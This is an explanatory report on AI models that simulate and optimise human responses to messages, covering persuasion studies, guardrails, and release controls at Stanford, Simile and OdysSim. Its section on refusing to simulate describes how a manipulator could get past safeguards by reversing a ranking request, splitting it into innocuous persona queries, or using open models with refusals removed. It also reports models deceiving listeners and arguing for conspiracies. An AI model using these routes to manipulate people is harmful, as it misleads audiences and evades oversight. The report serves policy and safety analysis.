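# Controls on AI models that can predict and manipulate human responses

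## What a human-response simulator is and who might misuse it

A human-response simulator is an AI model that predicts how people will react to a message. The user gives it a text, such as an advertisement, a public health notice or a chatbot's answer, and describes a reader or a group of readers. The model forecasts how many such readers will believe the claim, click the link, change their vote or stop reading. Today's simulators are mostly large language models, which learn to continue text by training on huge collections of human writing. Some research groups train them further on survey answers and psychology experiments.

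Such models are useful to social scientists because human subjects cost money, are hard to sample fairly and often do not answer. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) holds that a simulation should produce data that a researcher could use as if it came from human subjects. The model receives what the subject would have seen, such as a survey question, along with information about the person, which can range from an age and an ethnicity to the transcript of a two-hour interview. The paper recommends the more detailed information because a demographic label alone can lead the model to produce a stereotype.

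Readers differ, so a useful forecast is a distribution of responses rather than a single answer. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026), a study of opinion simulation, describes the task similarly: the simulator takes a survey question and, optionally, a demographic group, and produces a distribution of answers that should match the real one. The simulator is a function that takes a message *m* and a reader description *r* and gives P(*y* | *m*, *r*), the probability of each possible response *y*. The forecast for a mixed audience is the average of the groups' distributions, weighted by each group's share of the audience.

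*BehaviorBench* (2026), a set of tests for language models, compares two ways to get these numbers from a model. A researcher can prompt the model repeatedly to answer as one individual and count the answers, or ask it once for the whole distribution. Other simulators write the reply itself. Examples include the openly released models in *OdysSim* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which were built to produce a person's response from a conversation and a description of the speaker.

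### One function, two uses

A simulator can serve as a checker, testing whether a given message would leave readers with false beliefs. Suppose a bank drafts a letter about a credit card that costs nothing for the first year and £90 a year afterwards. The simulator predicts that four in ten readers will think the card is free permanently. The bank moves the fee to the first line and runs the simulator again, and the predicted share falls.

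Now suppose the bank's marketing department generates a thousand versions of the letter, runs them through the same simulator and posts the one with the most predicted applications. This is the optimiser use. The department has chosen the response it wants, *y\**, and searches for the message *m* that makes P(*y\** | *m*, *r*) as large as possible. If hiding the fee raises applications, the search will tend to find a letter that hides it, even if nobody in the department intends to mislead anyone.

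Both uses exist in published research. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker for deceptive dialogue. In one set-up, a language model plays a house seller trying to get a buyer to come to a viewing. After each remark, another model supplies the buyer's beliefs about the house, such as its size and whether it has a garage. The researchers call the gap between these beliefs and the true features belief misalignment. A seller can score badly without making a false statement, by letting the buyer go on assuming there is a garage when there isn't one. The researchers then used the gap as a penalty in reinforcement learning (training by reward and penalty) to make models mislead less.

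Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, trained a model to persuade a simulated listener whose psychological profile it could not see. The researchers have respectable applications in mind, such as clinical counselling and public health, but the model is rewarded at each turn for making the listener more receptive to its proposal, whether or not the listener's new view is correct. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) presents a single framework that can imitate different kinds of people receiving a message and also train the senders who try to persuade them.

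The main difference between a checker and an optimiser is that a checker needs a record of the facts to compare with the reader's beliefs. For many messages about politics or diet, no agreed record exists. Abdulhai and colleagues make the related point that an older measure, which adds up how much a listener's beliefs change, cannot distinguish a correction from a misdirection. An optimiser needs only a response that its user wants, so in this respect the harmful use is easier to set up. It is also hard to detect from outside, because a careful writer tries many drafts too and any single query looks the same in both cases.

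### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Laws and company policies on influence depend on finer distinctions than whether a text misleads. Suppose a woman selling a used car shows the buyer its service history and points out that similar cars cost more. That is persuasion, which uses facts and reasons and succeeds only if they survive the buyer's own scrutiny. If she notices that he is anxious about getting to a new job on Monday, and keeps returning to that fear until he signs without having the car inspected, that is manipulation, which bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning. If she tells him the car has never been in an accident when she knows it has, that is deception, which means deliberately causing a false belief.

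The distinctions follow a 2026 Google DeepMind paper by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* treats deception as a special case of manipulation and distinguishes manipulation from coercion, which forcibly narrows a person's options, and from nudging, which changes how a choice is laid out.

The buyer who signs in a panic may hold no false belief, so a checker that compares beliefs with facts would pass everything the seller said to him. A forecast that he will buy does not help either, since good reasons could have led to the same purchase. Manipulation depends on how the seller influenced him, and a simulator forecasts only the result. To catch manipulation, a checker would have to ask the simulated buyer further questions, such as whether he would still sign after a night's sleep, and it is unclear how well the answers would match a real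 person's. Anthis and colleagues call the underlying problem alienness, meaning that a language model can match people's answers on the surface while reaching them in a very different way from humans.

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether deception must be intentional. As Abdulhai and colleagues recount, some would also count causing a false belief unintentionally, or keeping silent while someone goes on believing a falsehood. Intent is hard to establish in a language model, which is a practical reason to measure the effect on the listener.

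### Why safety researchers want a model of readers

Safety researchers are interested in simulators mainly as a way to check AI systems. An ambitious version of this idea would fit into guaranteed-safe AI, a family of proposals that Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues set out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Testing an AI system on many examples can miss an important failure, so they want developers to provide a quantitative guarantee, ideally a mathematical proof, that the system stays within agreed limits. This requires a world model, which describes what a given output would cause; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable results; and a verifier, which establishes that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts a bound on the probability that it fails.

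Engineers can write the world model for an aircraft controller by hand. A chatbot affects the world through the people who read its output, so its world model has to include those readers. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm can depend on many facts about the world, including what the person does with it. Without a model of the reader, a verifier can rule out particular strings of words but cannot establish anything about their effects.

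A human-response simulator seems to be the part the proposal is missing, but it is weak by the proposal's own standards. A trained black-box simulator is at Level 1 on a scale of world models that runs from 0 to 5. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that any model of human behaviour can be both highly accurate and open to inspection. They suggest working around this by having the model specify a set of ways a person might behave, and requiring the system to be safe under all of them. But a set wide enough to be sure of including the real reader may also include a reader who reacts badly to any sentence, in which case no text would pass.

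Errors also accumulate. Dalrymple and colleagues estimate that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee over *n* steps should hold in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If a reader model is wrong about one message in a hundred, this lower bound falls to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, for a 100-message conversation.

Nora Ammann, one of the co-authors, accepted much of this in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Ammann did not think the approach was promising for safe chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain for formal specifications, or for problems that depend on what individuals do, unless something like the law of large numbers averages out their differences. On that reasoning, it would suit forecasting how a million readers respond to a notice better than how one user in distress responds. A commenter asked how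 anyone would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology, meaning a description loose enough never to be wrong about the person. The research has since moved to verified software, hardware and physical infrastructure such as energy grids, the focus of Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), which is the thesis of a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. It also concedes that timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through verified gatekeepers has become less likely. A simulator can be used to test text that people read, but probably not to prove that the text is safe.

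Other safety researchers have wanted AI systems to do without such models where possible. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) argued that "human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space", so a small change, such as a bug, could turn a system that predicts people's mistakes into one that exploits them. They also worried that once a system has learned what people approve of, a human auditor's approval is weaker evidence that its work is good.

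The same worry applies to a company that trains its assistant until a simulated reader raises no objection. The assistant may have become honest, or it may have learned what the simulator misses. Using the simulator only for testing would help, but the assistant could then no longer learn from it. A chatbot can hardly avoid human models altogether. Kumar and Garrabrant admitted that a system without human models is hard to put to good use, and they thought an AI trained on human text was much more likely to develop them than one trained in an artificial environment.

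### Who might misuse a simulator, and what could stop them

Misusing a simulator takes some combination of query access, the model's weights, personal data about the people to be influenced, and a channel for reaching them. Query access is the ability to run messages through the model. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy of them can run and alter it. The parties below have these things to different degrees. The developer is the organisation that trains the model and holds its weights.

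| Party | Queries | Weights | Personal data | Channel to the audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider without access | None, short of a stolen account | None, short of a theft or leak | Whatever they can collect or buy | Often: advertisements, social media accounts |
| Licensed user | Yes, on the developer's terms | Usually not | Often, on customers or voters | Usually |
| Employee acting alone | Yes, perhaps with fewer checks | Perhaps, depending on internal security | Perhaps, from company records | Little of their own |
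| Developer as an organisation | Unlimited | Yes | Yes, if it runs a consumer product | Yes, if it runs a consumer product |

If the developer publishes the weights, any outsider can download the model, strip out its refusals and run it without keeping a log. A licensed user, such as a market research firm or a political campaign, may already have an audience and data about it, and is constrained mainly by the developer's supervision. An employee acting alone might copy the weights, run forbidden queries or slip a tuned message into a product, but has to hide this from colleagues. The developer acting as an organisation doesn't have to hide misuse from colleagues, and it writes the refusal rules, grants the licences and keeps the logs. If it also runs a popular chatbot or a social network, it has the users' data and their attention.

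Seven kinds of control are relevant to these parties. Guardrails make a model that runs on the developer's servers refuse certain requests. Restricted release gives the model only to approved users, or only through an interface the developer controls. Legal bans, such as those in the European Union's AI Act, forbid certain manipulative uses of AI. Data protection law, especially the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), limits profiling, the automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict aspects of a person. A capability threshold commits a developer to extra safeguards once a model reaches a stated level of ability. Outside audits let people who do not work for the developer examine its models and its claims about them. Hardware isolation runs the model inside a secure enclave, a protected area that shields code and data even from the machine's operator.

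## GPT-4 picks the most harmful vaccine posts: guardrails on simulation

Developers built chatbot guardrails mainly to stop models from writing harmful text. A 2024 study by a group of social scientists showed that these guardrails can miss other harmful uses. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, refused to write messages against vaccination but would rank existing ones by how strongly they would discourage readers from getting vaccinated. This test was a small part of the study, which examined whether a language model can predict the results of experiments on people. How dangerous the ranking is depends on how accurate those predictions are.

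### Predicting seventy experiments

Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans. All were preregistered, meaning the experimenters recorded their plans before gathering data. The archive covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. An effect is the difference in average answers between people who saw one message and people who saw another, or none.

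To simulate an experiment, the researchers gave GPT-4 a description of a hypothetical respondent, the message a real participant would have read and the survey question that followed. They repeated this for a varied sample of simulated Americans in each condition of the experiment, then compared the average answers. For example, if the simulated respondents rate a fuel tax at 46 out of 100 after reading an argument for it and at 40 without the argument, the predicted effect is 6 points. The researchers can then compare this prediction with the effect on the real participants.

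Across all the experiments, predicted and real effects were strongly correlated. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, the 2024 draft by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85, where 1 would mean that the two lie on a perfect rising line and 0 that they have no linear relation. The version published in *Nature* in 2026 uses a somewhat different archive and makes a more modest comparison with people.

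| | 2024 draft | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Main archive | 70 experiments, 476 effects, 105,165 participants | 70 experiments, 469 effects, 119,330 participants |
| Megastudies | 9, with 346 effects | 15, with 606 effects |
| GPT-4 against human forecasters | Equal or better | Similar to their pooled forecasts |

GPT-4 might have reproduced results from its training text, which includes a great deal of social science. The researchers therefore separately analyzed studies that had not been published or posted before the model's training cutoff. The correlation stayed high, at 0.90 in the draft.

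The model was much worse at judging how large an effect would be. Steve Bickley, of the School of Economics and Finance at QUT in Australia, noted in a commentary on the published paper that GPT-4's estimates were around twice the real effects. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) found that human forecasters also overestimate effects on average, although their average forecast is still quite predictive. A twofold error matters a lot to a health department deciding whether a campaign is worth its cost, but not to someone who only wants the strongest message, because doubling every prediction leaves the order unchanged.

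The model's ability to rank similar messages is more relevant to misuse than its correlation across 70 unrelated experiments, which is high partly because some of the effects are large for obvious reasons. Megastudies, which test many interventions side by side, more closely resemble a campaigner's choice between drafts. Ashokkumar and colleagues found lower correlations in megastudies, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. The predictions were also weaker for field experiments, which measure what people do outside a survey.

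Bickley reports that GPT-4 did broadly well across demographic groups, though it was somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a Pew Research Center report (Smith, 2026), found larger problems. Synthetic survey respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic subgroups and to make some opinions look nearly universal. A campaign that relied on them might write separate advertisements for young women and older men when one would have worked for both.

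Individuals are even harder to predict. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested "digital twins", simulations of particular people built from what they had said about themselves. The twins' answers were about 75% accurate, but their correlation with the individuals' answers was only about 0.2. Both figures are possible because most people answer many questions similarly, so a twin that always gives the typical answer will usually be nearly right. A manipulator would learn almost nothing from such a twin about how one person differs from another.

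### The vaccine test

The researchers used their archives to examine several applications of the method, including pilot testing and choosing interventions, as well as its potential for misuse. GPT-4 refused to write messages that would discourage vaccination. But it complied when asked to predict the effects of existing social media posts about COVID-19 vaccines, whose effects on real readers' intentions were already known. According to the draft by Hewitt and colleagues, the five posts it ranked as most harmful had lowered people's intention to get vaccinated by 2.77 percentage points.

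That figure measures a change in survey answers after the researchers showed people a post. Fewer of them would have read the whole post on their own phones, and intending to get vaccinated is not the same as making an appointment. Still, the model identified posts that lowered people's intentions to get vaccinated, and it needed no new human data.

The refusal to write anti-vaccine posts would not have delayed a propagandist for long, since the internet already has plenty of them. The propagandist doesn't know which posts work, and finding out by testing them on people is expensive. Suppose readers rate their intention to get vaccinated on a 100-point scale and their answers have a standard deviation of 30. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 2.77 points, an experimenter needs about 1,800 readers for the post and another 1,800 for the control group. Testing a hundred posts this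 way would take more than 180,000 people, and a university ethics board would be unlikely to approve it. A panel of human forecasters would be cheaper and about as accurate as GPT-4, but the propagandist would have to find people willing to help.

### How much a ranking is worth

A simple model shows what a manipulator gains by picking the top-ranked message. Let *s* be the spread (standard deviation) of the messages' true effects, and let *r* now stand for the correlation between predicted and true effects. Assume the two are jointly normal, so that each follows a bell curve and they are related along a straight line. A message whose prediction is *z* standard deviations above the average prediction then has an expected true effect of *r* × *s* × *z* above the average true effect. The top-ranked of *N* messages has, on average, the *z* of the largest of *N* random draws from a standard bell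 curve. So

expected gain = *r* × *s* × E[max of *N*].

E[max of *N*] is about 1.54 for 10 messages and 2.51 for 100. With *r* = 0.5, which allows for the weaker results on similar messages, and *s* = 1 pp, picking the best of 10 messages gains about 0.77 pp over picking one at random, and picking the best of 100 gains about 1.25 pp. If the outcome is a yes-or-no decision, a gain of 1.25 pp among a million readers is about 12,500 people.

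| Correlation *r* | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.38 pp | 0.63 pp | 0.81 pp |
| 0.5 | 0.77 pp | 1.25 pp | 1.62 pp |
| 0.75 | 1.15 pp | 1.88 pp | 2.43 pp |

The table suggests that limiting how many messages a user can test is a weak guardrail. Cutting a manipulator from 1,000 messages to 100 removes less than a quarter of the gain, and even a limit of 10 leaves almost half of it. Making the predictions less accurate is more effective, since the gain falls in proportion to *r*, but it also makes the simulator less useful to the bank in the previous section, which wants to know whether its letter misleads.

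The right-hand column probably overstates what a manipulator could achieve. A correlation measured on ordinary posts may not hold in a search through a thousand machine-written ones, because the search also turns up messages that the simulator is wrong about. Only experiments can show how quickly this happens with human readers, and one large experiment has tested a modest amount of selection on people.

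### A predictor that chooses every reply

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025; later published in *Science*) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed politics with a language model. The experiments covered 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements about an issue before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

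In one arm the researchers added a reward model, a second model that scores the first one's output. They fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o on 56,283 of their own conversations to predict, from the dialogue so far, how much the participant's belief would change. At every turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, or 20 in the last experiment, and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. The reward model was thus a narrow simulator of human responses, which the researchers used to optimise the chatbot's persuasiveness.

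Using a predictor of belief change to choose among replies added 2.32 percentage points to the persuasive effect of openly available Llama models. The effect of the small version, Llama-3.1-8B, rose from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024. Training the Llama models to imitate some 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier dialogues produced no significant gain.

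The average gain was only 0.63 pp for models that companies such as OpenAI and xAI had already trained extensively. The reward model made no measurable difference to them in the second experiment and added 0.80 pp in the third. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, so the reward model has less variation to choose from (a smaller *s* in the selection formula). They also think their results understate what the method can do, because the reward model chose only among replies written under the same instructions, which limited the range of drafts.

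With the reward model, the share of the Llama models' claims that a fact-checking model rated as accurate fell by 2.22 percentage points, although nobody had trained the reward model to favour falsehoods. It had learned to favour replies that changed minds, and those replies contained about 1.15 more factual claims per conversation. The false claims seem to have been a by-product rather than the reason the replies were persuasive. When the researchers explicitly told the largest Llama model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims and was no more persuasive.

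A drop of 2.22 pp is small, and most of what the models said was true. But the researchers estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would move people by 15.9 pp, compared with 9.4 pp for the average condition. They also estimated that 29.7% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16.0% for the average condition.

Personal information made the chatbots only slightly more persuasive. The researchers gave some chatbots the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and in other versions trained the chatbot or the reward model on nine further facts, such as age and party. On average this raised persuasion by 0.43 percentage points, and no method added as much as 1 point. The poor results from digital twins also suggest that personal data adds little, though neither result rules out larger gains from richer data, such as years of private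 messages. On present evidence, someone trying to persuade a large audience would gain more from a better predictor of the average reader than from personal data.

It is unclear how far the effects would carry over to ordinary life. In the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained a month later, so participants were not just being polite to the chatbot. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that their participants were paid to take part in a survey, and that people may not be willing to argue with a machine about housing policy for nine minutes in their own time.

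### Persuaders trained on simulated listeners

The reward model needed tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants. A government or a large company can afford that, but it is an obstacle for most would-be manipulators. Training a persuader on simulated people instead would remove the obstacle. Several groups published work on this approach in 2026, including the persuader described earlier that learned to infer a listener's hidden psychological profile.

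*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* tackles a weakness of such training, which is that language models tend to be more orderly reasoners than people. Left to themselves, large models roughly follow Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. The researchers, a group at Princeton, wanted listeners who reason badly in the ways that people do, and took the equations for this from psychology and economics. One of them, Grether's α–β model, can be written for a question with two possible answers as

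new odds = (old odds)^α × (strength of evidence)^β,

where the strength of evidence is how many times likelier it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Setting α and β to 1 gives Bayes' rule. Take a juror who starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the defendant is guilty, which is odds of 1 to 4, and who hears evidence four times likelier under guilt. By Bayes' rule the juror should end at 50%. A juror with α = 0.5, who neglects the starting odds, ends at 67%. One with β = 0.5, who underreacts to evidence, ends at 33%.

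The group tested this on trials held at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. One side plays a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and a language model plays the court. Large models could follow the equations from written instructions, while small ones had to learn them by reinforcement learning. The researchers then trained small models as persuaders. Those that practised on a mixture of reasoners shifted beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more than those that practised only on Bayesian ones.

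These gains are relative, so a persuader that used to shift a belief by 10 points would now shift it by between 10.25 and 11.2. They come from persuading other language models, including GPT-5-mini, rather than the study's human participants, who checked the labels on the evidence. A persuader might do better against GPT-5-mini because it has learned something about biased reasoning in general, or because it has learned a quirk that language models share. Only a trial on people can show which, like those Google DeepMind has run on manipulation by its own models. For now, the evidence that a simulator helps persuade real people comes from Hackenburg and colleagues, whose predictor had learned from real people.

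### Refusing to simulate

Ashokkumar and colleagues call the existing refusals first-order guardrails because they stop a model from producing harmful content. They propose adding second-order guardrails, which would stop a model from simulating how people respond to harmful content unless the user has special permission. The vaccine test is good evidence that a guardrail of this kind is missing. Bickley likewise argues for protections against ranking, optimising and targeting harmful persuasion.

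Even first-order guardrails are inconsistent. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model that argued either for or against it. Several leading models with standard guardrails argued for the conspiracy when told to, and substantially raised belief in it. GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused, so developers can train a model to decline such requests, but some had not done so. Requests to simulate readers are much harder to judge than a user's explicit order to promote a conspiracy theory.

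A health department that wants to know which rumours to rebut first would submit the same posts as the propagandist and ask for the same ranking. The developer therefore has to look at who is asking, which is presumably why the proposal includes permissions. A manipulator can also disguise the request by asking which posts would most encourage vaccination, which produces the same list in reverse order. Or the manipulator can avoid asking for a ranking, and have the model answer one survey question as a 45-year-old nurse in Ohio who has just read a certain post, then as a retired teacher in Texas, and average the answers outside the model. These queries look like ordinary social science, even when viewed together.

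A filter could instead check the posts and block any simulation that involves recognisable vaccine misinformation. That would have blocked the test as the researchers ran it. It would not help much with political advertising, where there is often no agreed record of the facts and where a model that writes a campaign's advertisements has little reason to refuse to compare ten of them. It also would not stop the bank from searching for the letter that brings in the most applications, because every version of the letter is normal marketing.

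With a hosted model, the developer has to grant the permissions, because only the developer can switch off a refusal for a particular account. It could rely on a university's ethics board to vouch for academics, but market research firms and political campaigns have no such board, and a government may want the same permission for its health ministry and its propaganda unit. A permission can also reach people who were never vetted. Hewitt and colleagues put a public demonstration of their method online. It predicts the effects of experiments on American adults and runs on the cheaper GPT-4o-mini. A permission attached to the researchers' account would extend to every visitor unless the researchers did their own screening.

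Developers would also have to extend guardrails beyond chat to their fine-tuning services. In the British experiments, researchers supplied conversations to OpenAI's fine-tuning service and got back a reward model that predicted belief change. This was legitimate research by a team that included the UK's AI Security Institute, but a political consultancy could submit a file in the same format.

A second-order guardrail would stop careless requests from outsiders with ordinary accounts and slow down careful ones. It would not restrain a licensed user who abuses their permission, though the developer would have logs to read afterwards. It would restrain employees only if they reached the model through the same filter as customers, and people who train or test models often have reason not to. The developer itself can lift the guardrail whenever it likes, whether for a research team or its own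 marketing department.

An outsider can also use a different model. Ashokkumar and colleagues found that correlations remained high when they used prominent open-weight models in place of GPT-4. Users can remove the refusals from such a model, so a manipulator blocked by a hosted model's guardrail loses only the difference in accuracy. If the hosted model's predictions had a correlation of 0.5 with the true effects and the open model's 0.4, switching to the open one would lose about 0.25 pp of the 1.25 pp gained by picking the best of 100 messages, with *s* still at 1 pp.

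The open model may not be the worse simulator of the two. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* reports on Psych-201, a collection of about 26 million responses from some 208,000 participants in behavioural experiments. The researchers who assembled it found that training a language model to be a helpful assistant makes it worse at modelling human behaviour. The same training usually teaches the model to refuse, so a model that has never had it may simulate people better and have no guardrail to remove.

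Outsiders can further improve an open model's predictions with public data. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen-14B, a mid-sized open-weight model, on 2.9 million responses from 210 openly available experiments. In studies that were not in the training data, its predictions aligned 36% more closely with the real distribution of answers than before. A developer that considers simulation dangerous can make its model refuse on its own servers, but it cannot add that refusal to copies other people already have.

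## Stanford's simulated people and OdysSim: restricted and open release

A developer's control over a simulator depends on whether it publishes the weights (open release) or withholds them (restricted release). Staged release is a compromise between the two. OpenAI tried it in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model, publishing the smallest version in February and the full one in November while it watched for misuse.

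A team led from Stanford University built simulations of 1,052 real Americans and restricted who could question them. A group at Carnegie Mellon University built OdysSim, which simulates people in general, and let anyone download it.

### Agents made from interviews

For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited American adults who roughly matched the census on age, gender, race, region and education. Each participant spent about two hours talking to an AI interviewer, which followed a script that sociologists had written for an earlier project. The script asks for the person's life story, then moves on to current issues such as race and policing. A language model generated follow-up questions during the interview. The transcripts averaged about 6,500 words.

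To make an agent, the researchers put a participant's whole transcript into a language model's prompt and told the model to answer as that person would. They did not retrain the model, so anyone who had the transcript could recreate the agent on a different model.

The researchers then gave the agents and the participants the same tests. The main one was the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour. People do not always answer a question the same way twice, so the participants took the survey again two weeks later, which gave the researchers a yardstick for the agents:

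normalised accuracy = (share of the person's answers that the agent matches) ÷ (share that the person repeats).

In the first version of the paper, which used GPT-4o, the agents matched 68.85% of participants' answers, and participants repeated 81.25% of their own answers when asked again, for a normalised accuracy of 0.85. In the November 2026 version, which uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the best agents matched 72.8% and participants repeated 79.5%, for a normalised accuracy of about 0.92.

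Much of this accuracy does not depend on the interviews. In the first version, agents that knew only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology reached 0.71, so a model could have guessed most of the correct answers from that description alone. The digital twins had a similar weakness. The interviews did narrow the gap in accuracy between the best-predicted and worst-predicted ideological groups, from 12.35 to 7.85 percentage points.

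The interviews helped less in predicting behaviour. Participants played five economic games for real money, including one where they decided how much of $5 to share with a stranger. Agents with interviews made errors about as large as those made by agents without them. In the latest version, the agents still play more rationally than people do.

Someone choosing between messages most needs to know whether the agents react to an experiment as people do. The first version tested this on five published experiments. The human participants and the agents reproduced the same four original findings, and the correlation between their effect sizes was 0.98. The correlation is that high largely because one experiment, on how people judge a nursing home worker who deliberately harms patients, had an effect ten times larger than any other. Among the remaining four experiments, the correlation is about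 0.75, and the agents' effects were two to nine times too large.

Agents with only demographic facts came close, at 0.93, although they showed a clear effect in the one experiment where the real participants showed none. Five experiments are too few to say whether life stories help predict how a population will react to a message.

### What each access rule prevents

The participants had talked about their childhoods, families and politics, so a pseudonym would not hide them from someone who knew them. Park and colleagues worried that probing questions could reveal a participant's identity, and that someone might manipulate an agent into making a defamatory remark and attribute it to the real person. They spent more than six months working with Stanford's ethics board on the consent procedure. In 2024 they set out a plan to host the agents on a university server, behind an interface that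 would let researchers question the agents without receiving the interviews.

| Rule | What it prevents | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Academics who sign a usage agreement get aggregate answers to fixed questions | Reading one person's answers; trying out new messages | Stanford's server |
| Individual answers to new questions require a reviewed application | Questioning someone's agent without a stated purpose | The Stanford team |
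| A log records the use of every agent | Nothing directly, but it leaves a trace of misuse | Stanford keeps the log and the participant can read it |
| Participants can withdraw | Further simulation of a person who objects | The participant asks and Stanford removes the data |
| Academic use only | Sale of the agents, or their use in marketing | Stanford, under the consent terms |

The log and the right to withdraw are unusual. In *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals’ Personalities with Impressive Accuracy*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), lead researcher Joon Sung Park compares an agent to a person's genomic data, which should belong to that person. On this view, the participant is entitled to see what researchers do with the agent and to remove it wherever it is running.

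Stanford can easily carry out a participant's withdrawal while it has the only copy of the transcript, because deleting the transcript deletes the agent. The team promised to honour withdrawal requests for 25 years, to the best of its ability. Withdrawing from a model fine-tuned on participants' answers would be harder. Deleting the answers does not remove their influence on the weights, so the researchers would have to retrain the model without them.

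Averages can also reveal individual answers. The 2024 plan lets researchers ask about subgroups. Suppose a subgroup of 20 people averages 3.50 on a five-point question, and the same subgroup without its only Vermonter averages 3.42. The Vermonter's answer is then 20 × 3.50 − 19 × 3.42, or about 5. The server can prevent this by refusing queries about groups that differ by only a few people, or by adding a little random noise to each average.

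The Stanford team designed these rules to protect the 1,052 participants. The rules do less to protect the people a manipulator might want to reach with the agents' help. A propagandist would be more interested in a representative group's average reaction to each of a hundred posts than in any one participant's responses. The fixed questions prevent this, but researchers can propose new ones. Anyone applying for the more flexible access has to describe the project's potential harms to the participants. A reviewer who considered only those harms might approve a test of a hundred frightening health messages, because it would not hurt any participant. To protect the eventual audience, the reviewer would also have to ask how the applicant planned to use the message that tested best.

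By November 2026, Park and colleagues had made their code and aggregate results public. Academics can apply for access to the participants' de-identified survey answers and each simulation's answers. The researchers have not publicly released the interviews or the simulations built from them.

An outsider would have to break into Stanford's systems to get the transcripts. An approved academic could use the answers for another purpose, and the log would help only if somebody read it and recognised the problem. A participant looking at one agent's log might see a question about vaccines without knowing that the same user had asked every other agent a hundred versions of it. The researchers already have the transcripts, so mainly the consent terms and the university's supervision restrain them. Those limits became more important once several of the researchers had a commercial interest in simulated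 people.

### The company that grew out of the study

Park and his two Stanford advisers, Percy Liang and Michael Bernstein, founded Simile, which sells simulations of customers and other groups. In *Simulating Humans at Scale*, a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, Park says the founders felt comfortable offering the method to users once the study of a thousand people had shown it was accurate. *The Human Layer of AI*, a post by Simile investor Bain Capital Ventures, puts the company's funding at more than $200 million and its valuation at $2 billion.

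Park and colleagues say that Simile's founders did not take the participants' data with them to the company. They state that Stanford holds all of it, that the consent terms allow only academic research, and that nobody has used or will use the interviews or simulations commercially. Outsiders have no obvious way to check this. The researchers also disclose the three founders' roles and the equity that another member of the team, Robb Willer, holds in Simile. Banco Itaú, a Brazilian bank that helped to fund the study, is also listed as a customer on Simile's website.

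No such conditions applied to the method. The researchers had published the code for building agents from interviews, and the participants' consent could not govern how a company treated new interviewees. Simile collects new data, partly through the polling company Gallup. Marlar and Ritter report in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses* that about 1,000 members of Gallup's American panel gave in-depth interviews starting in autumn 2025, and that these interviews became the basis of a new set of agents.

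Simile's customers seem to face fewer restrictions than Stanford's academics. Park told Sequoia Capital that a customer names a population, Simile gathers data from real members of it, and the customer can then ask any question about the group. In February 2026, Simile's home page included praise from customers such as CVS Health and Wealthfront but no rules on consent, logging or withdrawal. The company may well set such terms in its contracts, where the public cannot see them.

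Simile says companies use its agents to rehearse earnings calls, model litigation outcomes and test policy changes. A customer could easily turn some of these services into a search for the most effective message. A finance director rehearsing an earnings call might find a sentence that investors would misunderstand and rewrite it, but could also learn which phrasing makes them overlook a bad quarter. Stanford asks applicants to state a purpose on its application form, but a company that sells access has less reason to turn away a paying applicant.

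Marlar and Ritter say Gallup will not use simulated responses for its published population estimates and will never present them as human answers. These commitments keep newspaper readers from mistaking a simulation for a poll, but they don't restrict what a client does with an accurate forecast.

*Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (2025), the original team's policy brief for Stanford HAI, asked policymakers and researchers to work together on monitoring and consent mechanisms. Simile's history suggests that policymakers were needed because a university can attach conditions to its data but not to a method it has published.

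### OdysSim, a simulator anyone can download

Zhou and colleagues released OdysSim in June 2026 with its weights, training data and code. The main model, OSim-8B, has only 8 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), so it can run on a good home computer.

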